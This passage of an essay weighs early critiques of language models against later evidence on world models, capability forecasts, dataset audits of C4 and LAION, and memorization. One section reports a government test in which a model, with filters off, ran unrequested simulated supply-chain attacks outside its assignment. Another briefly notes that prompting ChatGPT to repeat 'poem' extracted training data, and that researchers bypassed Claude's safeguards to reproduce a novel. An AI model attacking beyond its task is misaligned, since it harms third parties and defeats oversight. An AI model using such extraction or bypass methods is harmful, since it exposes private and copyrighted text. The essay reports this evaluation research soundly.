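Other experiments found models that performed well despite a badly confused picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The models then gave valid directions for new trips nearly every time. From those directions, the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models were implicitly following. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran above other streets.

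These flaws showed only when a trip went off course. When the experimenters forced a detour at about 1% of the turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to around two-thirds. Someone who knew the streets would have found another route. Bender and Koller had predicted roughly this kind of failure, in which a system handles familiar situations but fails in unfamiliar ones, and Michael expected the same of a learner that only listens.

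A second study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), happens to test an analogy from Piantadosi and Hill, who had compared learning meaning from text to working out gravity from the moon's movements, since gravity produces them. Vafa's team trained a model on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The law implied by its answers was nothing like Newton's, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used. The model had apparently learned many local rules for predicting orbits, but not the general law that explains them all.

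The 2024 study also tested models trained on Othello, and the results depended on which games the models were trained on. A model trained on randomly generated legal games passed the tests for a coherent world model almost perfectly, while one trained on real championship games failed them. Strong players make only sensible moves, so most positions never come up in their games. Directions for the shortest route have the same gap, since they never include recovering from a wrong turn.

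Whether text prediction produces a world model therefore depends on what the text covers and how varied it is. This fits neither the critics' claim that text prediction can't produce a world model nor the hope that better prediction always means a better grasp of the world. It also gives the critics some evidence, which they lacked in 2021, for choosing training data carefully. However, the data that worked best in these experiments was varied to the point of being random.

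### Are today's systems still covered?

Most of these experiments used models trained only on sequences, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training. Developers of the leading 2026 systems add several things the octopus lacked.

| Addition to text prediction | What it supplies | Did the octopus have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | Pairs of words and appearances | No, and Bender and Koller suggested it as a remedy |
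| Human judgments of answers | Evidence of what people wanted from a reply | No, although A's contented replies come close |
| Rewards for correct programs | The results of running code | No, and these are the pairs missing from the Java case |
| Software tools | Consequences of the system's own actions | No |

None of the leading systems is a pure language model, so their abilities can't refute a claim about pure language models. According to *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, the question of what text alone can teach "grows sharper rather than moot" as models move beyond text. That seems right for the theory, but the octopus argument is very little help in judging whether a current chatbot understands what it produces, because the argument's main premise is false of the chatbot.

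A critic who wants to extend the conclusion to these systems needs a further argument. The critic can argue that a system may lack intent, since it could learn from people's ratings to give replies they like without meaning anything by its words. But no similar argument is available for the world model, because a system that runs a program and receives the result is connected to something outside the text, even if only to a computer.

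Developers can't credit the additions with everything these systems have learned either. If feedback and images provide only Michael's toehold, then most of what the systems know about the world came from predicting text, and the critics were wrong about the main source of that knowledge. Llama 2's rough map of the world supports this view, since it formed without post-training. If most of the knowledge came from the additions, Bender and Koller's advice to look beyond form was better than their opponents admit. Settling this would require comparing a leading model's internal representations before and after post-training, which outsiders can't do while companies withhold the earlier versions.

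## The capability predictions checked, and how other forecasters did

The octopus and parrots papers consist mostly of arguments and contain few testable predictions. The table lists the clearest ones. Only results from pure language models can refute the claims about pure language models. The claims about captions and "dangerous knowledge" were broader, so results from other systems count for those too.

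| What the critics wrote | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" (2020) | Wrong by May 2020 | GPT-3 could add |
| A system trained only on form will have no useful advice for someone facing a bear with a few sticks (2020) | Unclear | GPT-3 gave passable advice, but only with help |
| Models will keep growing as long as size and performance rise together (2021) | Right | Developers kept adding data and computing, though not always parameters |
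| Automatic captioning "likely may never be good enough" to replace human captions (2021) | Unclear | Average error rates came close to those of professionals, but software sometimes invents whole phrases |
| Full retraining probably costs too much for even large companies to keep up with changing language (2021) | Unclear | Companies release models often but seldom say how much they retrained |
| Answers about "dangerous knowledge" are "synthetic and therefore not credible" (2021) | Wrong by 2025 | A model outscored virologists on questions about laboratory work |
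| Language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form" (2021) | Cannot be scored | Nobody listed the tasks in advance |

### Three plus five

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and printed five completions. They used a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the model either got the sum wrong or didn't answer. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2, and said they would argue the same of any pure language model.

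This was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published GPT-3 results that included perfect few-shot scores on two-digit addition. Gwern Branwen also tried Bender and Koller's arithmetic prompts on GPT-3, and it answered them correctly.

GPT-3 was still a pure language model. In his essay *GPT-3*, Branwen described working with "the raw model, with zero finetuning". Another early trial, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, explained that the model only guessed what text came next, and that nobody had trained it to answer any particular kind of question.

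GPT-3's answer refutes Bender and Koller's claim even if the model had simply memorized such an easy sum. They had said that a pure language model could not complete the sentence, and memorizing the answer is one way to complete it.

The experiment was also weak evidence about GPT-2. The octopus is tested on what it learned to do, which is reply as B. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, which often contain jokes, mistakes and exercises without answers, so a wrong answer could still be a plausible continuation. Michael saw the same problem in the BERT test about robins. A single failed prompt is far from enough to show that no model of that kind could succeed.

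### Advice about the bear

The same GPT-2 model gave no usable advice about the bear. Branwen tried this prompt on GPT-3 too, and *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that he got reasonable-sounding advice "with some cajoling". Michael thought the cajoling partly supported Bender and Koller, since a helpful companion wouldn't need a carefully written prompt. He also pointed out that roughly recalling what the National Park Service says about bears is different from inventing a weapon in an emergency.

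People who tried GPT-3 in 2020 often got mixed results. In the discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, one user described getting "amazingly coherent answers" by rerunning about one input in every four or five, but found the model poor at mathematics and Python programming beyond simple questions, at least with only two or three prompts. The answers left after discarding the bad ones show what a model can sometimes produce, but not what A would have received on a single try while running from the bear.

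The correct answer is also unclear. The National Park Service tells people to fight back if a black bear attacks, but usually to play dead if a brown bear does. Bender and Koller did not name the species or say how good the advice had to be.

Today's chatbots can readily explain the difference, but they are not pure language models. Even a pure language model trained on the web is trained on far more text about bears than the octopus saw. The original story, about an animal that has seen only two castaways' messages, therefore remains untested. But Bender and Koller used GPT-2 to illustrate it, which invited comparison with web-trained models, and that comparison made their example much less convincing within months.

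A less familiar question gave the critics better evidence. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how a writer named Smith asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answer was that there was nothing to worry about, because spiral stairs curve outwards. He asked three more times. One answer was that it depended on whether he had a TV, another was that it was unsafe, and another was that it was safe. People seldom write about walking downstairs this way, so GPT-3 had little text on the subject to draw on. Smith concluded that such algorithms "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean". Four answers can't establish that, but they do show that nobody should have relied on GPT-3 for safety advice.

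### Marcus's examples, two years later

Gary Marcus offered many more examples than Bender and Koller did. In January 2020 he published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 had failed. Given a prompt in which two trophies were put on a table and another was added, it gave the total as five. It also completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus called the knowledge GPT-2 had acquired "superficial and unreliable", and thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

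In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. By his count it got five to seven right, depending on how strict the grading was. He then tried six prompts from an article Marcus had co-written about the original GPT-3, and gave the newer version 4.5 points. One prompt was a story about someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice. The original wrote that the person drank it and died, while the newer version wrote that the person took a sip to see how it tasted. Alexander also tried similar problems, to check that OpenAI hadn't simply added answers to Marcus's examples.

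Some of the remaining errors arguably came from how the questions were worded. The newer GPT-3 still completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at how a real text would continue. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model returned "English".

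Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis ran their own retest. Their *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reported "some improvement" over two years. The 2022 version of GPT-3 gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject, but its errors were subtler. Its answers also varied less. When Alexander and the two researchers separately asked it about a lawyer who considers going to court in a bathing suit, the first 15 words of the two answers were almost identical.

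Neither retest measured GPT-3's general common sense. Davis and Marcus had designed their 2020 examples to be hard. They first tried them on a text game that used a version of GPT-3, discarded the ones it handled well, and did not record how many they had discarded. Bowman had objected to this kind of filtering. It makes later improvement likely, because when the original examples are all failures, a retest can hardly show a decline.

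Alexander attributed the improvement to the model's size, calling it a "bigger version of GPT-3". But OpenAI had made models trained on human feedback the default on its service in January 2022. His results are good evidence that the failures were temporary, but not that a larger model would have fixed them without that training.

### Captions

The prediction about captioning concerned speech recognition. Microsoft's researchers had reported in 2016 that their system made no more errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded phone calls, but Bender and colleagues were still skeptical in 2021.

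OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, is a better test because it works on many kinds of recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with professional transcription services on 25 recordings. The human transcribers' error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. People who corrected a computer's draft beat Whisper by 1.15 points.

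These figures are word error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Leaving out "not" counts the same as leaving out "um", though it matters much more to a viewer who depends on captions. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the audio segments they tested produced a phrase or sentence that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a false medical detail. Invented passages were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses.

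Neither study shows what the best software of 2026 can do, because both tested versions of Whisper that are now old. Many videos would have no captions without software, and automatic captions can clearly be good enough to improve on that. But Bender and colleagues were writing about replacing human captioners, and they noted that some Deaf communities prefer human captions together with a sign language interpreter. The prediction could turn out to be wrong for an ordinary lecture but right for a courtroom. It is also hard to disprove, because "likely may never" allows for the opposite outcome and sets no date.

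### Retraining a model to keep up with the world

Bender and colleagues feared "value-lock" because they doubted that companies could afford frequent full retraining. They suggested fine-tuning as a possible alternative, but thought it would need carefully chosen data.

The frequent release of new models doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because a new version isn't necessarily trained from scratch. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. A company may have made a new version by giving an existing model more post-training, which is closer to the alternative that Bender and colleagues mentioned.

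OpenAI said in its technical report on GPT-4 that most of the training data ended in September 2021, about 18 months before the model's release. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's documentation lists a cutoff of September 2024, about 11 months before release. So even the newest model starts with outdated information. Chatbots can partly make up for this by searching the web for recent articles, but searching doesn't change the associations they learned in training.

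Bender and colleagues' cost estimate was probably too pessimistic. They were writing when a single large training run was a major expense, and they did not foresee how much companies would be willing to spend. But the harm they had in mind depends on whether companies actually retrain a model fully each year, not on whether they could.

### When synthetic answers became credible

The remark about "dangerous knowledge" relies on a weak inference, "synthetic and therefore not credible". The accuracy of an answer doesn't depend on whether a person wrote it, so developers could still build systems whose answers deserved more trust.

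By 2025 a language model had outscored experts in at least one dangerous field. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and received questions matched to their specialties, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. A score below half doesn't justify blind trust, but such answers are clearly more useful than the clues for further searching that Bender and colleagues expected.

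Later assessments went further. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. Both companies were judging their own products, so they had reasons to overstate the models' capabilities as well as to understate them.

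According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others would install, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a defended company.

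The best evidence for the critics comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since so few people succeeded, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The language model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

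The result does not show that the 2021 remark was right, because an answer can be correct and credible without making a beginner good with a pipette. But it is evidence against treating a high score on a virology test as proof that a chatbot can turn a novice into a virologist. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much late-2026 models would help.

### Which tasks need only linguistic form?

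Recent results show how little the claim about manipulating form rules out.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In July 2025 the best system scored about 5% on the top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which contains research-level problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The next month OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

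Someone who read the paper in 2021 would have had no reason to expect research-level proofs from systems that were supposedly cheating on reading tests. A critic could reply that mathematics is manipulation of form, since a proof is a series of permitted steps from one line of symbols to the next. That is a respectable view, but it implies that handling "only form" is not much of a limitation.

Writing software is harder to describe as manipulating linguistic form, because programs have effects, and the models METR tests run programs and respond to the results. If the phrase covers that, it also covers most of what people do at a computer. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the figure for GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,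 which is as far as METR's tasks can reliably measure.

None of these systems is a pure language model either, so even success at a task that plainly needed more than form would not refute the original claim.

High scores also call for caution. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems before it issued the corrected set. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading programming test, had similar flaws. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so it is hard to say how wrong the scores were overall.

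The critics' suspicion of benchmarks has therefore held up better than their expectations about ability. Models are also still unreliable on long tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its research agents completed successfully. In Epoch's tests of everyday work, no model met the standard for an employee.

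### What other researchers expected

A year after the parrots paper, doubt about scale was normal among the critics' colleagues, not just those who studied ethics. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues reported a survey of 480 people in natural language processing. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, far fewer than the 47% that respondents had guessed. Those who disagreed weren't necessarily wrong, since developers soon added much more than scale.

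Some safety researchers also doubted that scaling would be enough. In March 2021, the month of the parrots paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt also works on safety. The dataset contains 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, and the best model got 6.9% of the test problems right. The researchers calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size on the same trend, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that scaling alone was impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

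That August, Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. But at the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, almost three years earlier than the forecasters had expected.

Minerva had 540 billion parameters, or about 5 × 10^11, vastly fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues had thought necessary. Google built it by further training PaLM, a large language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. For each problem, the model wrote many solutions, and the researchers took the most common final answer. When it wrote only one solution per problem, it scored 33.6%.

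This result contradicts what both camps expected. Minerva was trained only to predict text and had no calculator, so a pure language model could solve many problems far harder than three plus five. But better-chosen training text, written-out working and repeated attempts made a large difference, and extra size was not what broke the earlier trend. This partly supports the call for new methods. It also partly supports the critics, who had wanted researchers to choose data to suit the task, although Google applied this advice to one of the largest models in existence.

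Writers in the safety community also underestimated larger models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". The same writer later posted *larger language models may disappoint you* on the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish. The essay predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Nostalgebraist expected them to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but to remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and thought that "little will come of it". Minerva is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Nostalgebraist did accept that people would make wonderful things with the models, and that they might one day become parts of an artificial general intelligence.

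In February 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, recorded a more precise disagreement. It was about how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores at gold medal level. Christiano and Yudkowsky had warned for years that AI might advance dangerously fast, but both had considered this outcome unlikely.

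The Forecasting Research Institute had asked much the same question of a larger group in 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), experts gave a gold medal by 2025 an average probability of 8.6%. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, gave it 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.3%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

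### Alexander's bet on images

Alexander's forecast was one of the better ones. In 2022 DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often gave the properties in a prompt to the wrong objects. Vitor, a commenter on Alexander's blog, argued that the system would need a real model of the world to stop doing this. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem. They bet on five prompts, one of them for a stained glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator could get at least three of the five right at least once in ten attempts each.

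He declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen, but withdrew the claim when readers objected to his generous grading. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he reported that ChatGPT's newer image generator could produce all five scenes.

He deliberately kept his forecasting method simple and assumed that a past pattern would continue. *My Bet* describes how Marcus shows that a system fails at some trivial task, a larger one succeeds a year or two later, and critics then find a slightly harder task. Alexander stressed that Marcus could still be right that the models lack some essential kind of intelligence, but said none of Marcus's examples had identified it. The bet's outcome also can't show that making the models larger solved the problem, because the developers of image generators changed much more than size in those three years.

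### Was certainty the difference?

A forecaster's error can be measured the same way as a language model's, by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 16% for the Olympiad gold medal has an error of 1.83. At 8% the error is 2.53, and at 2.3% it is 3.77. The error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a person who calls something impossible has an infinite error if it happens.

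By this standard, "any pure LM" was the worst prediction in either paper. Bender and Koller softened it slightly with "We would argue", but gave no conditions under which they expected it to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues were also badly wrong about mathematics, by a factor of more than 10^23 in the number of parameters. But they made their claim conditional on the trend continuing and attached a number to it, so readers could see which assumption had failed.

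"Stochastic Parrots" was more cautious. It used "likely" in its predictions about both captions and retraining, and neither prediction has clearly failed. It expressed certainty mainly that language models lack understanding, which isn't a capability forecast.

On the evidence here, the critics don't seem to have been much worse at predicting capabilities than linguists, superforecasters or many safety researchers. The comparison is inexact because the critics gave no probabilities and answered none of the questions the others did. People who expected scaling to work were better at predicting the general direction, but even Branwen, who complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers "do not learn from any falsified predictions", didn't know which abilities would appear next.

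The critics' certainty may have mattered more for what happened afterwards. Christiano had to accept in July 2025 that an event he had considered unlikely had occurred. The critics argued that a whole class of system cannot understand language whatever its scores, so no score could force them to make a similar concession, and they could easily drop the single failed sum in an appendix.

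## Warnings about undocumented training data and encoded bias

The warnings about training data did not depend on forecasts of what language models would be able to do. Under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", Bender and colleagues argued that web text and the filters applied to it both leave out people with little power. They expected models to repeat the prejudices in such text and perhaps amplify them. Without documentation, nobody could trace a harm to the text that caused it.

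"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about subtle prejudice as well as slurs. One of its examples was a writer describing a woman's account of sexism as a "tantrum", which no list of banned words would catch. The paper also quoted Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, who had examined image datasets and called it "a fantasy" to feed AI systems the world's ugliness and expect them to reflect only its beauty. Birhane and Prabhu later ran some of the audits that tested these warnings.

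In 2021, the evidence that the training data was skewed came largely from surveys of who used certain websites. Researchers have since examined several of the datasets directly.

### What the word list removed from C4

Switch-C was trained on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built C4 from one month of web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a program rated less than 99% likely to be in English, and pages containing any word from the "bad" words list, regardless of context. The list came from a search engine project, which used it to keep such words out of autocompletions. Losing an autocomplete suggestion does little harm, but in C4 a single word could remove a whole medical article.

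A month after the parrots paper, Dodge, Sap and colleagues published an audit of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The auditors were not neutral, since they included Margaret Mitchell and William Agnew, whom the parrots paper credits with the point about the word "twink". But they released C4 both with and without the word filter, so anyone could check their results. The filter had cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

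In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The auditors read a small sample of these and found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were offensive or sexual, so the filter had some use, though it was crude.

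The auditors also used a program that guesses which variety of English a page is in:

| Variety of English | Pages the word list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

This strongly supports the warning about filters. But restoring the deleted pages would have raised the share of African American English only to about 0.11%, so most of the imbalance predated the filtering. Some of it may reflect how people write in different settings, since the program had learned to recognize dialects from tweets and few people write news articles the way they tweet.

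In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Lauren Klein, a scholar of data and the humanities, wrote that filtering with the list also removes criticism of the offensive words and discussion by people who want to reclaim them. She cited a study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, which found that the more sophisticated filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 favored text with features associated with wealth and education. Bender and colleagues had noted that nobody had measured what that filter removed.

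The audit gave more tentative evidence that bias in the data reaches the model. Dodge and colleagues asked a model built on C4 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, with nothing to indicate the answer. The model favored Jewish people and disfavored Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The auditors acknowledged that they had shown only a correlation. The gap in word use was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, but the auditors doubted that anyone could control many kinds of bias at once by selecting websites.

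### Hateful captions and abuse images in LAION

The nonprofit LAION publishes very large datasets of links to online images and their captions. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the largest, LAION-5B. LAION scraped the web in the way Bender and colleagues had criticized, and outsiders can inspect the result, although these datasets are not for language models.

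Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether hateful, targeted or aggressive language in captions became more common as the collection grew. They ran a detection program on 3.2 million captions from a dataset of 400 million and 12.8 million captions from one of 2 billion. It flagged 0.298% of the smaller sample and 0.344% of the larger. That is an increase of about 15%, but the researchers reported about 12%, a cautious figure that allows for sampling error.

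The share of hateful captions rose by this measure, but not necessarily because the dataset was larger. LAION had also loosened its rule for how well a caption had to match its image, which the researchers mentioned as a possible explanation. They relied on one detection program, and one of the captions it scored as very probably hateful was a political headline saying that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. The finding is still evidence against the hope that a bigger scrape will dilute its bad content. Even if the share stays the same, a dataset five times as large contains five times as many hateful captions.

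That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported a more serious problem: child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers compared the dataset with child protection groups' digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view any images. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. 404 Media also found messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their scrape might pick up such images.

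LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. Eight months later it released a cleaned version after checking the links against more than 16 million fingerprints. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and conceded that its original filters were not reliable enough. The old version is harder to recall because LAION distributes links rather than pictures, so there is no central archive to clean, and other people already had copies and had trained models on them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted those people to delete or clean their datasets and websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

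The confirmed cases amount to roughly one link in 5.8 million. Each of these images records a crime against a child, so they matter even though such a share would be negligible for most purposes. Documentation before release should have caught this content, and the tools to find it already existed. The case also shows that people can check a dataset too large for them to read. A computer can compare billions of images with a list, provided that somebody knows what to look for and runs the comparison.

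### Text that models memorize

Bender and colleagues warned that language models leak personal data and that larger models leak more. They based this warning on an attack on GPT-2 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who had the model generate hundreds of thousands of passages, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 of them were. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

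This warning has held up very well, including the part about size. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) tested whether models given the beginning of a passage from their training data would continue it word for word. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to a version of GPT-2 trained on other data. It completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%. Models also memorized a passage more often if it appeared many times. Sloppy data collection therefore makes the problem worse when it leaves in duplicates, and Birhane and colleagues noted that nearly 30% of LAION's 2 billion English pairs were duplicates.

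Post-training hides memorized text without erasing it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 such passages for about $200.

Books are now the most disputed case. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a short excerpt at least half the time. The figure for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023 was 4.4%. Since the two models are almost the same size, the difference most likely comes from far more training text and more copies of the book in it. Most of the books the team tested were barely memorized. In January 2026, some of the same researchers reported that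 they had bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce nearly the whole novel, whereas GPT-4.1 refused to continue after a small part.

### From undocumented to secret

The idea of documentation debt was too pessimistic in one respect, because outsiders learned a great deal about C4 and LAION's datasets after their release. The work was hard, though. Birhane and colleagues needed 6.2 terabytes of storage just to download LAION's 2 billion English pairs, and complained that building such a dataset takes fewer resources than auditing it.

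Secrecy has been a bigger obstacle to auditing training data than size. Nobody outside OpenAI can audit GPT-4's training data, because the company declined to describe in its technical report how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. LAION argued in its own defense that Stanford could find the abuse images in its dataset only because the dataset was open. That doesn't excuse publishing them, but similar material may sit undetected in closed datasets.

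The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers publish, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can disclose this information if they want to, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

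Lawsuits have given companies another reason not to disclose their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, among its sources. Writers cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. The same month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 mentioned only "publicly available sources". The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but it showed companies that naming their sources carried legal risk.

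The courts have not agreed on what the law requires:

- In June 2025 a judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.
- Another California judge ruled for Meta the same week because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence might often win.
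- In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them.

The parrots paper did not list copyright among the harms. Copyright has still done more than any argument about bias to make careless data collection expensive, because authors can sue over a copied book, while a speaker of African American English has no comparable claim over a web page removed from the training data.

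The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official form, from July 2025, developers name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Dodge and colleagues had recommended reporting where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. The European form mostly covers the first. Readers would learn from it that a model had trained on patents, the largest single source in C4, but not that a filter had deleted 42% of the pages in one dialect.

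### The rule that developers did not adopt

The companies that build the leading models have not followed the parrots paper's rule of collecting only as much data as they can document. Even people who took the warning seriously found the rule impractical. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a large public collection of web text, cites the parrots paper's concerns but calls building a big, up-to-date, manually curated collection "a very expensive, time-consuming task".

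A few projects stopped using a flawed model even though this disrupted their work. Klein describes how the makers of ml5.js, a programming library, found racist language in a sample language model and removed the model, which left the library unusable until they could train a replacement. A company with a popular chatbot is unlikely to do the same.

In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI, where Dodge worked, released Dolma, a documented dataset of 3 trillion tokens, about 19 times the size of C4. In 2025 another group published the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. A model trained on it performed about as well as the Llama 2 model of the same size, which Meta had released two years earlier. These projects suggest that a dataset can be both huge and documented, but that restricting it to text with clear permission reduces performance, at least so far.

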